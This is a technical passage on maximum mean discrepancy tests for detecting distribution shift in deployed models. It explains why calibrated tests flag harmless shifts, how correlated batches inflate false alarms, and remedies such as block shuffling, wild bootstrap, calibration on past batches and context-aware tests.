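Each layer of a classifier can discard information, so a test on an earlier layer may detect changes that never reach the output. Arnal and colleagues measured this with a representation they call MAGDiff. For a chosen layer, they multiply each weight by its input, which gives one matrix per image. They compute the distance from this matrix to the average for each class in the training data. With ten classes, every image becomes ten distances, which they compare using KS tests with the Bonferroni correction.

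On average across the datasets and shifts, these tests detected 40.7% of shifts with 100 images, compared with 24.7% for the same tests on softmax outputs. With 1,000 images, the rates were 80.4% and 59.2%. Tests on layers further from the output had more power. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, average power rose from 44.9% with the last layer to 53.7% with the third from last.

Some of the additional shifts detected did little harm. Blurring the MNIST digits barely lowered the classifier's accuracy. The table shows how often the tests rejected when half the images were blurred. The blur had six levels of strength.

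| Images per sample | Softmax, level 4 | MAGDiff, level 4 | Softmax, level 6 | MAGDiff, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 63.1% | 5.1% | 92.4% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 22.1% | 100% |
| 500 | 11.3% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 44.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Arnal and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage. For a user who wants alerts only when accuracy drops, softmax outputs are the better choice with 100 images, where using features this close to the model's decision reduced false alarms on this shift. But with 1,000 images, the tests on softmax outputs also gave a false alarm every time at the strongest level of blur.

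The lowest rejection rates on the softmax outputs are well below the nominal 5% level, so the corrected KS tests must also have been very conservative there. A permutation MMD test would probably have rejected more often, and its rates on the two representations might have been closer to each other.

### Pretrained embeddings

Analysts often use embeddings from a network pretrained on a large and varied dataset. This needs no new training, and it avoids using a network that has memorised the reference data, as long as those data were not in its training set. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a typical monitor, which computes MMD on embeddings with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth.

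The kernel still has to suit the embeddings. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) uses MMD to measure how far five datasets of questions about images differ from a standard one, VQAv2. It takes embeddings from a model before and after fine-tuning on VQAv2, with 1,000 examples per dataset, and the results are similar for both sets of embeddings. In units of 10⁻⁴, the MMD values are 23.0 to 23.8 for VizWiz, which has photographs and questions from blind people, and 21.9 to 22.5 for TextVQA, which asks about text in images. The other three datasets have values of 20.1 to 20.3, almost the same as the 20.0 to 20.2 for VQAv2 itself.

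The shared value of about 20 is suspicious. In the biased MMD estimate, the similarity of points to themselves contributes 1/1,000 from each of the two samples, or 20 × 10⁻⁴ in total. This estimator would give the reported values if almost every embedding resembled only itself, which happens when the bandwidth is far too small. The ordering of the two largest shifts is still plausible, but the figures are weak evidence that the other three datasets are close to VQAv2.

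Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that two-sample tests can give different results in different representations. They ran their MMD test on 470 numerical properties of Android malware, such as the permissions an app requests. Not every kind of data has a standard embedding, and for tables like this the columns themselves are often the practical choice.

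### Kernels that ignore chosen transformations

An analyst who knows in advance which changes should not count can build the kernel to ignore them. Giacofci and colleagues do this for a group of transformations, which is a set where combining any two gives another in the set and each one can be undone. Rotations of an image form a group, as do time shifts of a signal. The orbit of a data point is the set of all its transformed versions. Their null hypothesis is that P and Q give the same distribution over orbits.

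In the two-input example, if the group consists of all translations of x₂, each orbit is a line on which x₁ is constant, and the null hypothesis concerns only x₁. By design, the test then ignores the harmless shift of 0.1, but it also misses the harmful shift of 2.

For a group G, the invariant kernel averages an ordinary kernel over all transformed versions of both points:

k_G(x, y) = average of k(gx, hy) over all g and h in G.

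Since x and gx have the same set of transformed versions, replacing one with the other leaves k_G unchanged. The average is simple to define for rotations, or for shifts of a repeating signal, because these groups have a uniform probability distribution. Shifts along an infinite time axis have no such distribution, so Giacofci and colleagues introduce a weighting function that keeps the average finite. They prove that, with a suitable base kernel, the resulting MMD is zero exactly when P and Q have the same distribution over orbits. A permutation test keeps its level under this wider null hypothesis because the orbits of the pooled points are exchangeable.

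In practice they approximate the average with 16 random transformations of each point. Doubling this number made almost no difference to their results.

Level and power were checked on simulated curves, with 20 curves per sample and 300 repetitions at α = 0.05. In one experiment, both samples consisted of noisy sine waves, but their average starting positions differed. The invariant test rejected close to 5% of the time for every difference in position, while the ordinary MMD test rejected more often as the difference grew. In another experiment, the starting positions had the same distribution but the shape of the wave changed. The invariant test had clearly higher power than the ordinary one and, for all but the weakest change in shape, also beat a method that lines up the curves before testing them. Random differences in position are noise when testing for a change in shape, and the invariant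 test removes this noise by averaging over them.

The same pattern appeared in recordings of heart sounds. When one sample contained heartbeats cut at the first heart sound and the other contained heartbeats cut at random moments, the ordinary test rejected more often as the samples grew from 10 to 80 recordings, while the invariant test rarely rejected. When the samples came from normal and abnormal hearts, the power of the invariant test rose with sample size, while the power of the other two methods stayed near 5%.

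The group should contain only transformations that do not reduce the monitored model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that a mixture of rotations, shifts and zooms reduced their digit classifier's accuracy, so a test that ignored these transformations would have missed a harmful change. A rotation can also turn a 6 into a 9. The safest transformations to include leave the model's output unchanged, which an analyst can check by applying them to the reference data before deployment.

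Many harmless shifts do not correspond to a group of transformations that a kernel can be made invariant to. A change in the mix of clinics, for example, alters how often each kind of patient appears but does not transform one patient's record into another's. A test with an invariant kernel would still detect this change if the clinics' patients differ in ways that the invariance does not remove.

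## Why a correctly calibrated test rejects harmless shifts

An invariant kernel or a well-chosen feature space can make an MMD test insensitive to some harmless changes. If a harmless change still affects the features, the test will reject almost every time once it has enough data, even if its type-I error rate is exactly α, because the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical is false.

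### How the rejection rate grows with the sample

For a fixed kernel and two distributions P and Q with a positive MMD, the estimate of MMD² converges to its true value as both samples grow. The rejection threshold depends on how much the estimate varies around zero by chance when P = Q, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The threshold eventually falls below the true MMD², and the rejection rate then climbs towards 1. A smaller α gives a higher threshold at every sample size, but that threshold also shrinks towards zero.

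The linear kernel allows an exact calculation. Take the earlier model with two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, which correctly predicts the sign of x₁. When the mean of x₂ moves from 0 to 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, its accuracy stays at 100%. Suppose an analyst tests x₂ alone with n points per sample. The biased estimate of MMD² is then the squared difference between the two sample means. If the analyst knows that the variance is 1, the test can use

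z = √(n/2) × (difference between the sample means),

which is standard normal when P = Q. Its square is n/2 times the MMD estimate, so rejecting for a large estimate is the same as rejecting for a large z in either direction. The MMD test has become a two-sided z-test.

After the shift, z is normal with mean 0.1√(n/2) and variance 1. Therefore

rejection rate = Φ(0.1√(n/2) − c) + Φ(−0.1√(n/2) − c),

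where c is 1.960 for α = 0.05, 2.576 for α = 0.01 and 3.291 for α = 0.001.

| Points per sample | Mean of z | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no shift | 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1.58 | 35.3% | 16.0% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.16 | 88.5% | 72.1% | 44.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.00 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |

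The top row is the type-I error rate, which stays at the level the user set at every sample size. The other rows are false-alarm rates on a harmless shift, and they depend heavily on sample size. At α = 0.05, a clinic with 100 patients a month in each sample would get an alarm about one month in nine. With the same model and the same shift, a hospital network with 5,000 would get one almost every month.

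The sample size needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size. To reject 90% of the time at α = 0.05, a test needs about 2,100 points per sample for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and about 210,000 for a shift of 0.01. A test on an online service with millions of requests a day would therefore detect even the smaller shift. The same relationship holds for Gaussian kernels, because their MMD² is also proportional to the square of the change in the mean when that change is small.

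The rejection rate approaches 1 only if both samples grow. With 100 new patients and an unlimited reference sample, the mean of z is 1, and a test at the 5% level rejects only 17% of the time.

Deployment data almost never have exactly the same distribution as the data used to build the model, so the strict null hypothesis of identical distributions is usually false before the test begins. With large enough samples, a test with a characteristic kernel always detects the difference. When a monitor uses such a kernel and has plenty of data, a rejection mostly confirms that the samples were large enough.

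### What a smaller significance level changes

Lowering α reduces the alarm rate at a fixed sample size, but a larger sample can raise it again. With 1,000 points per sample, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the alarm rate on the harmless shift from 61% to 15%. With 5,000 points per sample, the rate at α = 0.001 is 96%.

The test rejects the harmless shift 90% of the time at about 2,100 points per sample for α = 0.05, 4,200 for α = 0.001 and 7,600 for α = 0.000001. Making α 50,000 times smaller therefore increases the sample size needed for that rejection rate by a factor of only 3.6.

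The analyst would have to lower α again whenever the samples grew to keep the alarm rate from rising. Holding the rate at one half requires α = 6 × 10⁻⁷ with 5,000 points per sample and α = 1.5 × 10⁻¹² with 10,000. A permutation test would need at least about 1.7 million permutations to reject at the first of these levels.

A smaller α also reduces power against harmful shifts. Under the earlier labelling rule that reverses when x₂ is above 2, the same model errs on 2.3% of the original points. After the mean of x₂ moves to 0.1, it errs on 2.9%, so the shift is harmful for a user whose margin is half a percentage point. The inputs are the same as in the harmless case and only the labels differ, so the rejection rates in the table also give the test's power against this harmful shift. With 1,000 points, lowering α to 0.001 cuts the rejection rate from 61% to 15%, whether or not the shift is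 harmful.

A stricter significance level helps if harmful shifts reliably move the data further than harmless ones. Suppose the harmful shift is 0.2 standard deviations and the harmless one is 0.1. With 1,000 points per sample and α = 0.0001, the test rejects 72% of the time for the harmful shift and 5% for the harmless one. But with 5,000 points per sample, the same α rejects 87% of the time for the harmless shift, so α has to be chosen for the sample size. The analyst also has to know in advance that harmful shifts are larger, and on real data they often are not.

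### Seven harmless and seven harmful shifts

The most direct evidence comes from *When to Trust a PFN*, in which Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors on 14 datasets. The detectors monitored two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Both are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from millions of synthetic tables. A PFN uses a set of labelled rows, called the support set, to predict the labels of new rows without further training. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain images or texts that other pretrained networks turned into embeddings.

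A shift counted as harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Each batch had 128 rows. Every detector's threshold was set so that the detector raised an alarm on 5% of unshifted batches.

The paper calls its MMD baseline D-MMD and cites work on deep kernels for it, but its appendix describes an ordinary Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. The detector applies this kernel to the PFN's internal features and compares each batch with the support set using the biased estimate of MMD². It does not learn a kernel, so the results do not show how a deep kernel would perform.

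The threshold came from scores on unshifted batches, with 50 calibration rounds per run, rather than from permutations. This is sound because the score of a new unshifted batch is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so it is unlikely to be among the highest. For their own detector, Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a threshold keeps the type-I error to at most α + 1/(K + 1) with K calibration batches, which is about 7% here. The same argument applies to any score that the analyst fixes in advance. Every calibration batch is also compared with the same support set, so if the network represents support rows differently from new rows, this raises the calibration scores too and does not cause alarms by itself.

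The table gives the change in accuracy and how often the MMD detector raised an alarm. The first seven shifts count as harmless.

| Dataset | What changed | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men to women in the 1994 US census | +9.4 | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | Emergency to elective admissions | +2.3 | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | New reviewers | −1.5 | 34% |
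| Credit Default | University to graduate-school education | −2.8 | 100% |
| Folktables | Some US states to others | −3.1 | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | Calls before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed | −4.4 | 100% |
| CelebA | Pairing of hair colour and gender in photographs | −4.5 | 46% |
| CivilComments | Comments that mention a demographic group | −7.4 | 91% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | −8.9 | 100% |
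| Waterbirds | Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected photographs | −12.4 | 68% |
| UCI Heart Disease | Cleveland to Hungarian patients | −15.6 | 100% |
| PACS | Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | −27.9 | 100% |
| Covertype | Forest at higher altitude | −83.5 | 100% |

The detector raised an alarm in every run on five of the seven harmless shifts. On the other two, it raised an alarm in 34% of runs for Amazon Reviews and 46% for CelebA. A calibration error of a couple of percentage points cannot explain such rates, so the detector must have responded to real differences in the features.

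On average, the detector raised an alarm in 83% of runs on harmless shifts and 94% on harmful ones. If half of all shifts were harmful, only about 53% of its alarms would be for harmful shifts, so a user would learn very little from an alarm. The alarm rate also didn't track the loss of accuracy. The detector always raised an alarm on Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but missed about a third of the batches from CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

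These harmless shifts were large enough to detect without huge samples. With 128 rows in each sample, a z-test on a single column has a 98% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean. The differences between men and women in the census data, for example in working hours and occupations, are far more visible than that. In many real deployments, a harmless shift can therefore cause alarms from the first batch.

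A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. On Diabetes Readmission, Bank Marketing, Credit Default and Folktables, the MMD score had an AUROC of 1.000, so practically every shifted batch scored higher than every unshifted one. Preventing false alarms on these datasets would require a threshold above the scores of the harmless shifts, and the detector would then miss any harmful shift with lower scores.

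Whether a shift is "harmless" or "harmful" is debatable near the boundary. With 1,280 test points before and after the shift, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most 2.0 points. The losses of 4.4 points on Bank Marketing and 4.5 on CelebA are more than twice that, so they are probably real, and a user who tolerates losses of up to three points would want those alarms. That user would still get needless alarms every time on Adult Income, Diabetes Readmission and Credit Default.

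Other detectors in the comparison had related problems. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven shifts of each kind.

| Detector | Alarms on harmless shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell the batch from the support set | 91% | 89% |
| MMD on the network's features | 83% | 94% |
| KS tests on the network's features | 63% | 90% |
| KS tests on the softmax outputs | 53% | 88% |
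| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 65% |
| CALD, using TabICL | 43% | 95% |

The classifier test raised alarms slightly more often on harmless shifts than on harmful ones, so replacing MMD with another general two-sample test does not help. Using the softmax outputs instead of the features removed some false alarms and reduced detection only slightly. This fits the earlier results on blurred digits, but more than half of the batches with harmless shifts still caused an alarm. The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the known classes compared with its distance from the data as a whole. It raised fewer alarms on harmless shifts but missed a third of the batches with harmful ones.

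CALD, Nguyen and colleagues' own detector, checks for lost performance by retraining part of the model to contradict its own predictions. It had the best balance, but it still raised an alarm on every batch from Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. They chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, which a real user would not have. They report that a single fixed rate gave similar average detection.

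### Accuracy depends only on the model's mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues explain the alarms on harmless shifts with the formula for lost accuracy given earlier, which is their Lemma A.12:

loss of accuracy = E_P[(r − 1) ℓ].

Here ℓ is 1 on the model's mistakes and 0 elsewhere, and r is the new density divided by the old. The formula holds because an average over Q equals an average over P with weights r.

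The mean embeddings behind MMD differ by a very similar expression. If φ is the kernel's feature map, the same change of weights gives

μ_Q − μ_P = E_P[(r − 1) φ(X)],

and the MMD is the norm of this difference.

Both formulas add up the same changes in density, r − 1, but the loss formula multiplies them by ℓ and the MMD formula multiplies them by φ. For a model that is right 90% of the time, ℓ is zero on 90% of the original distribution, and changes there add nothing to the loss. With a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) has norm 1 at every point, so changes in density can affect the MMD wherever they occur, including among inputs the model always gets right.

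A change in the mix of two groups shows how far the two quantities can diverge. Suppose that a hospital has emergency and elective patients, and that the share of elective patients changes by t, while patients within each group stay the same. Let e be the model's error rate in each group. Then

MMD(P, Q) = |t| × MMD(emergency, elective)

and

loss of accuracy = t × (e_elective − e_emergency).

The MMD depends on how much the two groups differ under the kernel, while the change in loss depends on how differently the model performs on them. On Diabetes Readmission, TabPFN's error rate was 11.4% for emergency patients and 9.1% for elective ones. Raising the share of elective patients by 30 percentage points would therefore raise accuracy by 0.7 points, and lowering it by 30 points would reduce accuracy by the same amount. The MMD would be the same in both cases, and a large hospital would get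 an alarm either way. The experiment replaced all emergency patients with elective ones, and the detector fired every time even though the model had become more accurate.

A very small total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels rules out a large drop in accuracy, but a large distance does not imply any drop. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so accuracy cannot change by more than this distance. Nguyen and colleagues state a weaker bound of twice the distance.

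MMD on unlabelled inputs does not give even this one-sided assurance. It cannot detect a change in how labels relate to inputs, and two input distributions with a tiny MMD can still have a large total variation distance.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the lemma that no monitor based on features alone can match its alarms perfectly to harm. The lemma shows that accuracy and distance depend on different parts of the data, which makes a mismatch likely but does not prove it unavoidable. The two-input example proves it, because the same shift in x₂ is harmless under one labelling rule and harmful under the other. Any detector that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs must therefore raise alarms equally often in both cases. To do better, a monitor needs labels or an assumption about where the model is likely to fail.

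### Hospital records over time

An earlier study with the same first author, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), examined a drift of this kind in hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, including diagnoses and laboratory results from the first 48 hours. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using admissions up to mid-2017, and then monitored it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021.

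The patients changed over this period, which included the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share who died within 14 days ranged from 2.95% to 4.50% across half-years. The model's performance fell little or not at all, so Nguyen and colleagues treat every alarm as a false positive. They compared their own monitor, D3M, which looks for disagreement between plausible versions of the model, with several shift detectors, including a permutation MMD test with a deep kernel. They plot the alarm rates without tabulating them, and report that D3M's was low compared with the others.

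The detectors in this experiment received only 200 patients at a time. Each half-year had about 7,400 to 19,000 patients, and a hospital network might well test all of them together. In the z-test, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations causes an alarm 8% of the time with 200 patients per sample and 99.7% of the time with 18,000. Testing whole half-years would probably have produced far more alarms on the same harmless drift.

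The same study included a harmful shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and tested it on mixtures with patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the detectors, including MMD, flagged the change. But a hospital cannot tell from an MMD alarm whether its patient population is ageing in a way the model handles badly or drifting in a way it handles well.

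### Silence with few data points

With very small samples, the MMD test instead misses harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in the D3M study with 10, 20 and 50 points from the new distribution, on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They set α at 0.10, so a test that could not detect a shift would reject about 10% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates of the deep-kernel MMD test.

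| Harmful shift | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease, new hospitals | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Camelyon17, slides from a new hospital | 42% | 62% | 69% |

For heart disease, the test did no better than chance with 10 or 20 patients. Camelyon17 was the only dataset on which it detected the shift more than half the time, and it needed 20 images to do so. A deep kernel is particularly unsuited to such small samples, because the data are needed both to train a neural network and to run the test.

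The CIFAR-10.1 results are odd because power should rise with the sample size, but the rejection rate fell from 24% to 5% as the sample grew. The difference is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 24% probably reflects an unstable kernel or a calibration problem with a sample size of 10, rather than real sensitivity to the shift.

The 5% rate with 50 images came from a lack of data, not from a tolerance for small changes between photograph collections. Other experiments with the same pair of datasets show that an MMD test can detect the shift. The Gaussian-kernel detector in *When to Trust a PFN* flagged CIFAR-10.1 in 68% of runs with batches of 128, and Liu and colleagues' deep kernel detected it 74% of the time with about 1,000 test images. The three rates do not form a single power curve because the kernels and features differ between these studies.

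A test is robust to harmless shifts if it raises no alarm on them but still detects harmful shifts of practical importance. Measuring how often it raises no alarm on harmless shifts is not enough to show this, because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 100%. As an example, the table gives the probability that a z-test at α = 0.10 raises no alarm for a harmless shift of 0.1 standard deviations and for a harmful shift of 0.5.

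| Points per sample | Silent on the harmless shift | Silent on the harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 70% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 50 | 86% | 20% |
| 200 | 74% | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 28% | below 0.1% |

With 10 points, the test rarely rejects the harmless shift, but it also misses the harmful shift in 70% of cases. With 50 to 200 points, it distinguishes the two fairly well. This range depends on the sizes of both shifts, which monitor users rarely know, and it would not exist if the shifts were equally large.

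The same caution applies to the harmless shift in Amazon Reviews, where MMD raised no alarm in 66% of runs. Nearly every other detector that Nguyen and colleagues tried on it also raised no alarm in most runs. The change of reviewers probably moved the features only slightly, and the MMD test should detect it with larger batches.

Some users might test only a small random subset of their data to reduce alarms, but this also makes the test miss more harmful shifts. Suppose a hospital network has 5,000 patients per sample, a harmless shift moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, and a harmful one moves it by 0.3. Testing 100 random patients from each sample at α = 0.05 gives an alarm 11% of the time for the harmless shift, but only 56% of the time for the harmful one. If the network instead uses all the patients and raises an alarm only when the sample means differ by more than about 0.125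 standard deviations, the alarm rate for the harmless shift is still about 11%, but the test almost always detects the harmful one. This is because using all the data gives a more precise estimate of the size of the shift.

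## Dependent batches, changing context and repeated tests

A test's type-I error rate can also exceed its stated level α when P and Q are equal. The permutation test keeps this rate at or below α only if the pooled points are exchangeable, and records from one day, one hospital or one user often are not. A monitor runs its test many times, so false alarms accumulate even if each test is valid.

### Correlation within a batch

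Suppose a clinic compares scans of three new patients with scans of three earlier ones, and each patient has two almost identical scans. All six patients come from the same population, so P = Q. With a suitably narrow Gaussian kernel, the similarity is close to 1 for two scans of the same patient and close to 0 for scans of different patients. In each sample of six scans, 3 of the 15 pairs come from the same patient, so the mean similarity within each sample is about 0.2. The mean similarity between the samples is about 0, so the unbiased estimate of MMD² is about 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0 = 0.4.

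Only 20 of the 924 ways to divide the 12 scans into two samples of six keep both scans of every patient together. These 20 give an estimate of 0.4, while the others give 0.156 or less. The p-value is therefore 20/924, or 0.022, and a test at the 5% level rejects. The test would reject for any six patients, so its type-I error rate is 100%.

The threshold is too low because most shuffles split at least one patient's scans between the two samples, which makes the shuffled samples more alike than samples of different patients can be. The analyst should shuffle whole patients instead. All 20 ways of dividing the six patients then give a statistic of 0.4, so the p-value is 1. Each sample has only three independent units, not six, which is too few for a 5% test to reject with any kernel.

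Much weaker correlation can raise the type-I error by a similar amount in large batches. Suppose everyone measured on the same day shares a small random effect, perhaps from a laboratory machine's calibration, and let ρ be the share of the total variance due to the day. The reference sample has n values from n different days, and the new batch has n values from a single day. When nothing else differs, the z-statistic from the previous section has variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ/2 instead of 1. The table gives the resulting type-I error at α = 0.05. A permutation test that shuffles individual values would have nearly the same threshold, and so nearly the same type-I error.

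| Share of variance from the day, ρ | 100 per sample | 1,000 per sample | 5,000 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 42.3% | 70.1% |
| 0.05 | 29.3% | 70.1% | 86.1% |

Larger samples make the problem worse, because they reduce the noise from individual patients but not the effect of the day.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured false alarms on dependent data using a Gibbs sampler. The sampler draws points from a distribution by changing one coordinate at a time, so successive points are similar. Both samples had 500 points from the same two-dimensional normal distribution. A permutation MMD test at the 5% level rejected 4.0% of the time when all the points were independent, 52.8% when one sample came from a Gibbs sampler, and 68.0% when both did. In a second experiment, with synthetic sounds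 that changed slowly over time, the same test rejected a true null hypothesis at least 96.5% of the time.

### Blocks and the wild bootstrap

One remedy for data in time order is to shuffle blocks of consecutive points, which keeps most of the correlation between neighbours. In simulations from *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026), shuffling individual points of a dependent sequence gave a type-I error of 48.8% at a nominal 5%. Blocks of 5 points reduced it to 10.4%, blocks of 10 to 7.3%, and blocks of 20 to 4.5%. *DOMIC* (2026) tests for changes in how variables depend on each other, and its type-I error stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of 5% with blocks of 20 or 50.

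Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer units to shuffle. With 60 points per sample, blocks of 20 give only three units per sample, so a 5% test can never reject.

Chwialkowski and colleagues adapt the wild bootstrap instead. The version for independent data multiplies each term h_ij by two independent random signs. For a time series, they replace the signs with random multipliers that change slowly:

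W_t = e^(−1/l) W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent standard normal variables and l sets how long the multipliers remember their past. With l = 20, neighbouring multipliers have a correlation of 0.95, and those 60 steps apart have a correlation of 0.05. Points close together in time therefore get nearly the same multiplier, and the simulated null distribution keeps the effect of their correlation.

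The test's type-I error provably approaches α as the series grows, if the series is stationary (its behaviour does not change over time) and the dependence fades quickly enough. The table gives the rejection rates for the normal samples, where the null is true. The last column is for a variant that subtracts the multipliers' average from each multiplier and usually has more power.

| Samples | Permutations | Wild bootstrap | Wild bootstrap, centred multipliers |
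|---|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| One from a Gibbs sampler | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Both from Gibbs samplers | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The most accurate version of the test requires samples of equal size. For unequal sizes, Chwialkowski and colleagues use centred multipliers, which gave rejection rates of 10% to 11% with Gibbs samples and 11% to 15% with the sounds. A monitor that compares a small batch with a large reference sample must use this second version. At sample sizes similar to those in the experiments, its type-I error could therefore be two or three times the nominal level, though still far lower than if it shuffled individual points.

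Neither remedy helps with the day effect, which does not fade within the batch. Every value in the batch shares it, so rearranging the batch cannot show how much the effect varies from day to day, and data from other days are needed.

### Calibration on past batches

To use those data, the analyst computes the MMD between the reference sample and each of K earlier batches. The threshold for the next batch is the 1 − α quantile of the K scores. By the bound that Nguyen and colleagues prove in *When to Trust a PFN*, mentioned earlier, the type-I error is then at most

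α + 1/(K + 1).

If the batches are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. The threshold is the j-th smallest of the K old scores, where j is (1 − α)K rounded up. The new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most (K + 1 − j)/(K + 1), which is never more than the bound.

With 50 past batches and α = 0.05, this probability is 3/51, or 5.9%. An analyst who wants it to be at most 5% can use 19 past batches and raise an alarm only when the new score exceeds all of their scores. A 1% level requires 99 past batches, almost two years of weekly data.

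The bound is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have collected, but a hospital usually sets one threshold and keeps it. If batches are independent, the long-run false-alarm rate with K = 50 varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, so some hospitals will get twice as many false alarms as they expect and others hardly any.

Calibrating on past batches accounts for ordinary variation between days, because the old scores include day effects too. Suppose ρ = 0.01, so the day effect has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the calibration period is long and the batches very large. The threshold then corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.196. A shift of 0.1 causes an alarm on only 17% of days, whether it is harmless or harmful, whereas the ordinary test would eventually flag it every day as batches grew. A shift of 0.5 still causes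 an alarm on 99.9% of days.

To get this benefit, the analyst has to use whole past days as the calibration batches. Records drawn at random from many pooled days don't share a day effect, so they would again give a threshold that is too low. Nguyen and colleagues assume independent random draws in their proof. Such draws are exchangeable, and whole days are too if their order carries no information.

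The order of the batches matters if the data have a trend or a season. A threshold calibrated on summer batches doesn't guarantee the same false alarm rate in winter. Weekly cycles can also concentrate false alarms on one day. If Sundays always have the highest scores and a 5% threshold is calibrated on all days, every false alarm will fall on a Sunday, and about one Sunday in three will have one. Comparing Sundays only with past Sundays would fix this, but calibration would take seven times as long.

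The analyst must also fix the kernel, the bandwidth and the batch size in advance. Nguyen and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover the learning rates they chose using shifted data. Past batches set the baseline for calibration, so if the model already performed badly on some of them, similar batches will not raise alarms later.

### Context-aware tests

If the analyst knows what varies between batches, the test can account for it. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a camera whose reference images come from day and night, while a new batch comes only from the night. An ordinary MMD test would raise an alarm every night. They call the time of day the context, C, and instead test the null hypothesis that, at every context that occurs in deployment, the data have the same distribution as the reference data with that context.

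The test statistic is an average of conditional MMDs:

T = average over c of ‖μ_(P|c) − μ_(Q|c)‖²,

where μ_(P|c) and μ_(Q|c) are the mean embeddings of the reference and deployment data with context c. The average runs over the contexts of a quarter of the deployment points, which they hold out for this purpose. Few points share exactly the same context, so they estimate the embeddings by kernel regression. In effect, each held-out context gives a weighted MMD in which only points with similar contexts count.

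Ordinary shuffling would put daytime images into the simulated deployment batches. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that a point with context c belongs to the deployment sample. They reassign each point to deployment with probability e(c), recompute T, and repeat this 100 times. Suppose the reference sample has 500 day images and 500 night images, and the new batch has 1,000 night images. Then e(night) is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, and e(day) is zero, so every simulated batch contains only night images, as the real one does.

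In their first experiment, the context is standard normal in the reference data, and the data given the context are normal with the context as their mean. Each sample had 1,000 points. In deployment, they narrowed only the distribution of the context, a harmless shift for which a user would want no alarm. They measured calibration by the largest gap between the distribution of 100 p-values and the uniform distribution that a perfectly calibrated test would give. Chance alone would usually produce a gap between 0.05 and 0.15.

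When the spread of the context halved, the ordinary MMD test had a gap of 0.96. For a test that rejects too often, a gap this large means that at least 96% of the p-values were 0.04 or lower, so the false-alarm rate at α = 0.05 was at least 96%. The context-aware test had gaps of 0.06 to 0.10 across all the settings. These gaps are consistent with a correct level, but 100 runs cannot establish it precisely. A gap of 0.10 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15% at α = 0.05.

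A simpler method keeps only a subset of reference points whose contexts match those of the new batch, then runs an ordinary test. This worked fairly well for a single numerical context but failed in a harder experiment with ImageNet photographs. In that experiment, the context was a classifier's predicted probabilities for six broad classes, and the new batch contained only images that the classifier assigned to one of them. The subset method had a gap of 0.89, while the context-aware test had a gap of 0.08.

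The context-aware test can also have more power. When the images in one of the six classes changed but the mix of predictions did not, its AUROC with 1,024 images was 0.95, compared with 0.65 for ordinary MMD. The context-aware test gives little weight to comparisons between different classes, which add noise. With 128 images, both tests were close to chance.

Cobb and Van Looveren's method requires the deployment contexts to occur in the reference data as well, so it cannot use "hospital" as the context when a new hospital joins. The points must also be independent given the context. Adding the time of day to the context does not remove the dependence caused by a badly calibrated machine that affects everyone that day. A change in the context itself can also do harm. If a model performs worse on emergency patients and their share rises, a test with admission type as its context is designed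 not to flag the change.

### The cost of repeated tests

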